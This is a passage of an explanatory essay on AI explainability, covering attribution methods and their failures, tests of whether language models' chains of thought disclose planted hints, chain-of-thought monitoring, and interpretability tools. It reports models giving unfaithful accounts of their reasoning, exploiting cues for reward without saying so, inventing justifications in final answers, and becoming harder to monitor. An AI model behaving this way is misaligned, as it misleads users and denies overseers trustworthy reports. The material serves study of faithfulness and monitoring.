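The difference matters for discrimination. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, the interventional attribution for ethnicity will be zero. The conditional attribution may not be, because postcode can reveal ethnicity. Both results are correct, but a lender that reports only the zero shows only that its model does not use ethnicity directly. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans. They left body mass index out of the model, and it still received a conditional attribution because it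 was correlated with factors such as waist circumference.

Both versions have technical problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional version requires a further model of how the factors are related, which can be wrong. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that accounts for which factors influence which, but somebody has to supply that causal knowledge. The choice between the two main versions is still controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score by 8 points therefore also needs to know which version the lender used.

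### Local approximations and slopes

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. The weights in that sum are the attributions. They describe the model near this case and may be wrong elsewhere.

Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and researchers display the slopes as a saliency map, a picture that is brightest where the slopes are largest. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a baseline, such as a black image, into the real image, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies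 that average by the total change in that pixel's value. Like Shapley attributions, the results add up to the difference between two outputs, in this case those for the real image and the baseline.

A slope and a share are different quantities even in a model that anyone can read. In the loan example, the slopes are the weights in the formula, which are the same for every applicant. Address has a larger slope than income (2 points against 0.5), but it had a smaller share in the refused applicant's case (4 points against 5). The slopes also depend on units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would make its slope a thousand times smaller without changing any decision.

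### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output to the input, until all of them were random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change substantially when that learning is removed.

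In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the pairs. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. They argue, using a medical example, that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have revealed anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

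Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the layers, produced almost the same map however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and so did its combination with GradCAM. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, and the researchers showed that they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

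Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After randomisation, the signs of its attributions no longer matched the original, so pixels that had counted for a label might now count against it. But the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the slopes are, and the digit stands out even if the network has learned nothing. An analyst who only looked at the attribution image could mistake it for a real explanation.

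*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of an untrained network. This limits the original result, since a method that fails on pictures of one object may still reflect what the model has learned on other tasks, but it does not make saliency maps of ordinary single-object pictures any safer to interpret by eye.

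Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier built to be interpretable, found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not support that conclusion, because a method that drew a new, meaningless picture for every set of weights would also pass. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, though failing is a good reason to reject a method for tasks such as debugging.

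### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared the methods. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies who used them at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the explanations often disagreed. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

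The researchers turned these complaints into measurements, such as the proportion of the top five factors that two explanations share, or the proportion that both rank in the same position. They applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, to models trained on four datasets: records of 4,937 American defendants, records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a large collection of news articles, and a set of photographs.

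In the defendants' data, which have only seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that factors one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods agreed more on which factors belonged in the top five, but any two selections of five factors from seven share at least three. Disagreement was worse for the news articles. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which large regions mattered, with a correlation of about 0.9, but the pixel rankings from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

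Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures slopes and the second measures something closer to shares. As the loan example shows, these can rank factors differently even when both are correct. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression, a readable model, though it was often stronger for neural networks. Someone who sees two different rankings usually can't tell whether the methods measure different things or one ranking is wrong.

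The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose SHAP and rarely the method that multiplies slope by input. Some chose a method because it had better theory or was newer, because people normally use it for tables of data, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it would hide the kind of surprising rule that developers use explanations to find.

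According to the paper's summary, 86 per cent of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from only the 14 people who said they encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The result is suggestive, but the sample is too small to support a precise percentage.

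*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by training models so that different methods explain them more similarly. The developer chooses how much agreement to aim for. This training would give people fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can make the same mistake. People can also deliberately produce explanations that misrepresent a model.

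### Predicting what a change would do

An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied whether attributions can answer such questions. Its theorem covers any method with two properties. The attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output, and when a model adds up separate effects, each factor's attribution depends only on that factor's effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties.

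The result is easiest to understand with one factor. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 50, and a woman who earns 60 thousand scores 60. The attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income gets +10. Two models can both fit this description even if a rise to 65 thousand would take her score to 62 in model A and to 58 in model B. Their averages can still match because they can score other applicants differently, so both give her income +10. Someone who sees only that number cannot tell whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

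Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two patterns of behaviour that a user wants to tell apart, provided the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. They express the consequence in terms of two error rates. Suppose a user tries to decide from attributions whether a factor matters. Her sensitivity is the rate at which she detects factors that do matter, and her specificity is the rate at which she clears those that do not, each taken for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that

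specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly. These methods might also work better on real networks than on the invented pairs.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time, recorded what the network did, and compared this with what the attributions would lead a user to expect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because those networks were fairly simple and these methods depend only on how the network behaves near the case being explained. On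 images, every method was close to random guessing.

These results are consistent with the LendingClub experiment, in which SHAP values did help to lower predicted risk, because that experiment tested a case the theorem doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, where the log odds of default are a weighted sum of the factors, and they moved each factor to its average. In a weighted sum, that move changes the output by exactly the factor's SHAP value. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a refused applicant could use SHAP in the same way with a neural network.

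SHAP values still divide the gap between a score and the average according to a stated rule, so the theorem doesn't make them false either. But it is a mistake to read them as predictions, as researchers studying cancer trials did when they concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten inputs with no false alarms and more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect, as long as the output cannot jump too abruptly. A lender could easily do this, but an applicant without access to the model could not. The number of runs needed grows exponentially if several factors have to change together.

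*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a more recent preprint, claims that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete when the factors are strongly correlated. Suppose salary and total income are nearly interchangeable. A lender that trains its model twice may get two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on salary and the other on total income. A ranking faithful to each version would reverse when the lender retrains, while a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid both problems only by leaving the two factors unranked. The preprint uses proof-checking software to verify its argument, which guards against logical errors but doesn't show how often real factors are correlated strongly enough to matter.

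In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still cite the disagreement between methods and the failed sanity checks as reasons for caution. They recommend attribution methods for debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation.

### Models that need no separate explanation

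Using interpretable models, as Rudin proposes, avoids several of these problems, since anyone with the formula can calculate how a change in income would affect the prediction. Whether this is practical depends on how much accuracy a developer has to give up.

Krishna and colleagues reported the accuracy of the models they trained on tables of data, as the proportion of correct predictions on records kept back from training:

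| Model | Defendants | German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression tied for first place on the defendants' data. On the German data it came second to a random forest, which combines 50 decision trees, but the test used only 200 applicants, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about two people. These results fit Rudin's claim that readable models often do as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful factors. But they are weak evidence for a general rule, because both datasets are small and the researchers were studying explanations, not trying to build the most accurate model of each kind. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, by contrast, gave up some accuracy when they set aside their neural network.

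Images and text are harder. A single pixel, for example, has no fixed meaning. The same bird can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a weighted sum of pixels would be of little use even if somebody could read it. One alternative is a concept bottleneck model, which estimates concepts that people have chosen and bases its answer only on those estimates. To identify a bird's species, it might first estimate wing colour and beak shape. A user can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

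Barez and colleagues report that these models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts omit something relevant. Newer versions recover it by letting additional information through the bottleneck, but people can't interpret that information, so the model becomes less transparent. Other researchers restrict a network's structure, for instance by allowing it fewer connections. This also reduces accuracy, although larger networks can recover some of it. The size of the loss depends on the task, and the good results on tables of loan applicants do not carry over to images or text.

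A readable model can also mislead its user about which factors matter. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues used a technique called Lasso, which produces a short list of factors by giving most of them a weight of zero. If several genes carry nearly the same information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. A biologist could read every weight correctly and still conclude that the dropped genes were irrelevant. When the researchers switched to a related technique, Elastic Net, the model spread its weights across correlated genes. The choice of technique therefore partly determined which genes appeared important, and the weights do not show why someone made that choice.

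Krishna and colleagues made a larger choice of this kind with the defendants' data. They trained their models to predict whether COMPAS, the court score from Rudin's example, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. Whether the person had reoffended within two years was one of the seven inputs. That is a reasonable set-up for studying explanations, but someone who read only the weights of the logistic regression could easily mistake this model of COMPAS ratings for a model of reoffending.

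## Tests of whether language models state what influenced them

Attribution methods produce numbers, but a language model can describe in words how it reached its answer. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers call models trained to do this at length reasoning models. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in building models or datasets, 244 also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. Those papers are right only if the chain of thought is faithful, which is also the condition for trusting an attribution.

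### How the hint test works

Nobody has a full list of what influences a language model's answer, so researchers add one influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, they infer that the hint changed it and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

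Suppose researchers ask a model 500 questions. The answer switches to the cued option on 100 of them, and the chain of thought acknowledges the cue in 25 of those cases. The acknowledgement rate is 25 / 100, or 25 per cent. The other 400 questions are excluded because the cue didn't change the answer, so there was no influence to acknowledge. Because it excludes these questions, the rate does not show how easily cues change a model's answers. A model that switched on only four questions and never mentioned the cue would score 0 per cent, but it would have only four unacknowledged changes in 500 answers, compared with 75 here.

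*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the method of adding a cue to a prompt and checking whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Some prompts contained solved examples whose correct answers were always in the same position, and others suggested an answer. Both kinds of cue influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them.

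In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the gains soon levelled off. When training led a model to exploit cues for reward, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the Anthropic study as concluding that people who read the reasoning may catch bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

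### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, from nine families. The 498 questions came from two standard tests, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong answer.

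One cue only reordered the options so that the target came first. It produced just 186 switches and added no text for a chain of thought to mention, so Young left it out of the main rates. The other five produced 10,276 switches. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer, and compared its verdicts with those of a second method that combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models:

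| Cue in the prompt | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
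| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models' scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size predicted little, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. A model's average can also hide large differences between cues. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader in 96.4 per cent of switches but the professor in only 24.2 per cent.

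Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, which would explain why models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often. But the cues were also worded differently. The prompt with the stolen key explicitly told the model to use the information, and an instruction is harder to ignore than an opinion. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

Choosing between models by acknowledgement rate alone can favour the one with more hidden influences, because the rate does not account for how often a model switches. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate but switched only 612 times, leaving about 369 switches unacknowledged. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3 per cent of its switches, but it switched 1,308 times, leaving about 415 unacknowledged.

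DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The higher score is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

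Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), examined the judging by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 switches. The faithfulness rate was 74.4 per cent with a keyword search alone, 82.6 per cent with the search followed by the panel, and 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The combined method and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most on the cases where a professor suggested the answer. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the combined method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. In a typical case, the chain of thought mentions that the professor suggested B and adds that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, and the text is never sent to the panel. Claude Sonnet 4 does not count it because the text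 presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is better for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The same model chose a different answer when no professor was mentioned, so its claim of an independent analysis is doubtful. But the mention is enough to prompt a closer look from someone screening for outside influence.

The models' rankings also depend on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the combined method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These shifts contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable. There are no human labels to show which classifier is more accurate. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, perhaps a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), although the median chain from one model was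 3,818 tokens long. It could easily have missed acknowledgements in the longer texts.

A change in a model's answer between two runs is imperfect evidence of influence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran three small models 200 or 500 times on each question, with and without a suggestion from a professor, a friend or a dog. All three sources made the suggested answer more likely, and the dog's opinion had about as much effect as the friend's. On average, a suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

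Suppose a model picks option C in 30 per cent of runs, and a cue raises that share to 54 per cent. If researchers compare one run without the cue to one run with it, they will see a switch to C in 38 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.54). Even if the cue had no effect, they would see a switch in 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.3), so more than half of the apparent influence could be chance. Young limited this problem by using the setting that makes outputs as repeatable as possible. But Young compared each cued run with only one uncued run, and when a model is nearly undecided, even an irrelevant extra sentence might change its answer.

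### What the final answer leaves out

Most users read the final answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it at all. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words associated with the cue, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the cued wrong answer:

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
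| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would therefore miss most of the cases in which the chain of thought contains a sign of the cue. Part of this gap comes from the format. The prompt asked for one option, and many final answers were a single letter, which cannot acknowledge a cue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave a single-letter answer in 447 of the 452 cases in which it followed the grader cue. The keywords may also exaggerate the gap, because they included "source" for the metadata cue and "evaluation" for the grader cue, and either word can appear by coincidence in thousands of words of reasoning.

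Some final answers were misleading as well as short. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain of thought that high blood sugar supported option B. It then answered D, the option suggested by a planted hint, and justified it with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. A user who saw only the final answer would have read a medical reason for a choice that came from the hint. Young read only about 60 cases closely, so it is unclear how common such invented arguments are.

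### Whether a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the cue

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava objected in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short text must leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

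The researchers first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which did not acknowledge the influence in at least 80 per cent of the cases where they switched answers. They then ran other tests on those same cases. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. Another test altered a model's weights to remove the information in individual reasoning steps. For the smallest Llama model, removing at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases that the test could assess.

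These results show that the text often helps to produce the answer, but not that it discloses why the model gave that answer. A loan officer whose manager tells her to refuse an applicant might write a memo about the applicant's missed payments, find it convincing, and refuse. She might have approved the loan if someone had blanked out the memo, so the memo passes the test even though it does not mention the manager. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a similar problem in models. When they switched their answers to match a hint without acknowledging it, a standard faithfulness metric scored them in the wrong direction.

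Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the cue. With the professor cue and k = 16, the chance was nearly 90 per cent for one small model and below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the increase with k as a sign that responses omit the cue because space is limited.

But the chance of at least one mention in k responses rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the cue. If each response independently mentions it with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A p of only 13.4 per cent gives 90 per cent at k = 16, yet a user who reads one response would still see no acknowledgement about six times in seven. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves barely rose for two other cues in the small models, whereas randomly occurring faithfulness should produce similar growth for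 every cue. But a very low p would also produce a nearly flat curve, so the difference between cues does not settle the question.

Their most informative experiment separated two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. To measure the indirect effect, which passes through the chain of thought, they combined the original question with the chain of thought the model had written after seeing the cue, and measured how much more probable the cued answer became. To measure the direct effect, they combined the cued question with the original chain of thought. For example, if the cued answer's probability starts at 10 per cent, rises to 40 when only the chain of thought changes, and rises to 25 when only the question changes, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points and the direct effect is 15.

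With the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not acknowledge the professor. This is good evidence against the view that models merely add such text after settling on an answer. But a reader could not learn from the text that the argument leaned towards C because of the professor's opinion.

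The experiments also relied on a weak judge. Only 36 per cent of the chains of thought it marked as acknowledging the cue did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the real acknowledgements. The researchers used cases without any of the cue's words to repeat the two tests of whether the text mattered, and their conclusions held.

The objection is right that a chain of thought can contribute to an answer without mentioning the cue. It is weaker as a defence of chains of thought as explanations. Every explanation omits something, but the hint test counts only cases in which the omitted factor appears to have changed the answer. If an applicant's postcode had reversed a lender's decision, she would not be satisfied with an explanation that left out the postcode, even if the rest were accurate.

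### A complete account and a useful record

A developer monitoring a model for misconduct needs less from its reasoning text than the applicant does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes from its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. On this view, the hint test is an unfavourable case, because a model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing out any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites findings that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that a model may otherwise keep writing long after its answer is fixed.

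Repeated runs also help a developer detect misconduct. If a chain of thought reveals a certain kind of misconduct 25 per cent of the time, and the misconduct occurs in 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one chain of thought reveals it is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7 per cent. At a rate of 2 per cent, close to the ceiling that the Anthropic study reported for exploiting cues, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The refused applicant has only one decision, so a lender that offered her the chain of thought as its legal reasons would be relying on the single-run rate. If the influence leaves no trace in the text, the text helps neither the developer nor the applicant, and researchers would have to look for evidence in the model's internal activations.

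A developer can also remove a known cue's influence instead of trying to get the model to report it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second model checks whether the explanation cites the hint as an influence. If it doesn't, the procedure deletes the hint and runs the question again. This guarantees a perfect score on the hint test if the second model makes no mistakes and the outputs are repeatable, but someone must first know which part of the prompt to suspect.

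A model's reasoning text can be more or less informative than another model's. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, earlier reported that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. In September 2026, it stated that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading Astra's chain of thought is less able to detect what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card, a safety document published with the model, calls the decrease substantial and reports it at most output lengths. Shorter outputs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

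The statement concerns how well a monitor can detect behaviour and is not a hint-test score for Astra. It does mean developers cannot assume that encouraging results from earlier models still hold. OpenAI continues to monitor all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as code execution, but according to its system card, the main protection is training the model to behave as intended, and monitoring is an additional layer.

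## What studies of a language model's internals can establish

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, including a letter from the applicant, and answers "approve" or "refuse". An auditor would like to say that the model refused an applicant because of her missed payments, and that nothing else that matters influenced the decision. The model's chain of thought can't support that claim, because models often leave out influences that changed their answers, so the auditor may want to look inside the model.

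She would need evidence that the model represents the missed payments somewhere in its computation and that changing that representation changes the decision. She would also have to account for every other cause large enough to matter. Suppose she worries that the model also marks down tenants. The application form doesn't ask about housing, but the letter may mention a landlord.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Researchers mostly examine activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text. Unlike the network's weights, which stay the same, activations change from one text to the next and from layer to layer.

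### Detecting a factor in the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. The auditor could collect letters from 1,000 known tenants and 1,000 known owners, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe that computes a weighted sum of them. If the probe correctly sorts 95 per cent of new letters, the activations contain enough information to tell tenants from owners.

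The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues explain that later layers may never use it. The probe may also have picked up something that correlates with renting, such as a lower income. And a sufficiently complex probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. The auditor could assign each employer named in the letters a random label and use it wherever that employer appears. If the new probe gets 90 per cent of those labels right, the first probe's 95 per cent for tenancy is weak evidence that the model encodes tenancy.

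Researchers can go further and delete what the probe found. If h is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights, they replace h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that the probe reads and leaves everything else alone. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model's decisions then change, the deleted information probably contributed to them. If they do not change, the model may still be using a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

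### Splitting activations into readable parts

The auditor has to decide in advance what a probe should detect, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal things she did not think of. This second, smaller network learns a large dictionary of patterns and represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers need such a method because a single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated concepts. They call the patterns features, but "internal features" is clearer because it distinguishes them from pieces of information about an applicant.

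Training minimises the sum of two losses:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations h, and zᵢ is the strength of internal feature i. The reconstruction loss, on the left, penalises inaccuracy. The sparsity loss, on the right, penalises using many internal features or using them strongly. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two. Some invented figures show what is at stake in that choice:

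| Description of the same activations | Reconstruction loss | Sum of strengths | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal features | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| One internal feature | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

At the lower setting, the autoencoder describes the activations with two features, and at the higher setting with one. An auditor would therefore report a different number of things happening inside the same model.

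Researchers usually label an internal feature by reading the passages that activate it most. A feature that activates on landlords, leases and rent would be evidence that the model represents tenancy. But a feature may not activate in every case its label covers. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails to activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its role. An auditor who relied on the tenancy feature to find every tenant could miss some for the same reason.

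The dictionary also varies between training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, but rare ones vary a great deal, which is a problem for auditors because they are often looking for something rare.

Finally, the reconstruction is never exact. Researchers measure how much it preserves by replacing the original activations with it and checking how well the model still predicts text. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the activations deleted, and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 90 per cent, of the lost performance. The auditor cannot tell whether the missing 10 per cent includes the model's treatment of tenants. Barez and colleagues add that even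 an accurate reconstruction may compute the same numbers in a different way from the model.

### Changing activations and watching the decision

Researchers intervene on a representation to show that it affects the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

Suppose the auditor writes two letters that are identical except that one applicant rents her home and the other owns it. The log-odds of approval are −1 for the tenant and +1 for the owner. The auditor then reruns the model on the tenant's letter, replacing one component's activations with those from the owner's run, and the log-odds rise to 0.6. The replacement recovers (0.6 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the difference. This is causal evidence that renting affects this decision and that much of its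 effect passes through this component.

She could have learned the first of those facts with less work by comparing the two decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar advice to people who use attributions. Patching is more useful when she needs to know where the effect arises, or when signs of tenancy appear throughout the letter and she can't edit them out cleanly.

The results depend on the test's setup. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that altering activations can put a model in a state it would never normally reach, and that measuring the output differently can reverse the ranking of components. Suppose patching component A raises the probability of approval from 50 to 70 per cent on one letter, and patching component B raises it from 98 to 99.5 per cent on another. A has a much larger effect on the probability, but B has a larger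 effect on the log-odds (1.4 against 0.8).

Redundancy causes more serious trouble. Suppose the model has two routes from tenancy to refusal, and either is enough to make it refuse. If the auditor disables only one of them, the model still refuses, so she might conclude that the disabled route has no influence. She has to disable both to see the effect, which she can only try if she knows about both.

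A circuit is a set of connected components in a model that produces a behaviour. Ideally, a circuit would be small, the behaviour would disappear without it, and it could produce the behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely meet all three conditions and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. An auditor with such a circuit could say that the model relied on missed payments, but she could not rule out another important reason for the refusal, because the unexplained part is large enough to contain one.

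### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

An attribution graph is meant to show the whole path from a prompt to the next token. Researchers first train a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from internal features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then run a prompt through it and draw a graph in which each node is an active feature and each link shows how strongly one feature directly influenced another. The complete graph is usually too large to read, so they remove weak links and group similar nodes.

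In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. The other dealt only with the last digits, using internal features that worked like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The model then combined the results. Together they are enough to determine the answer. For example, if the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

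When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They suggested that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add through training on the answers.

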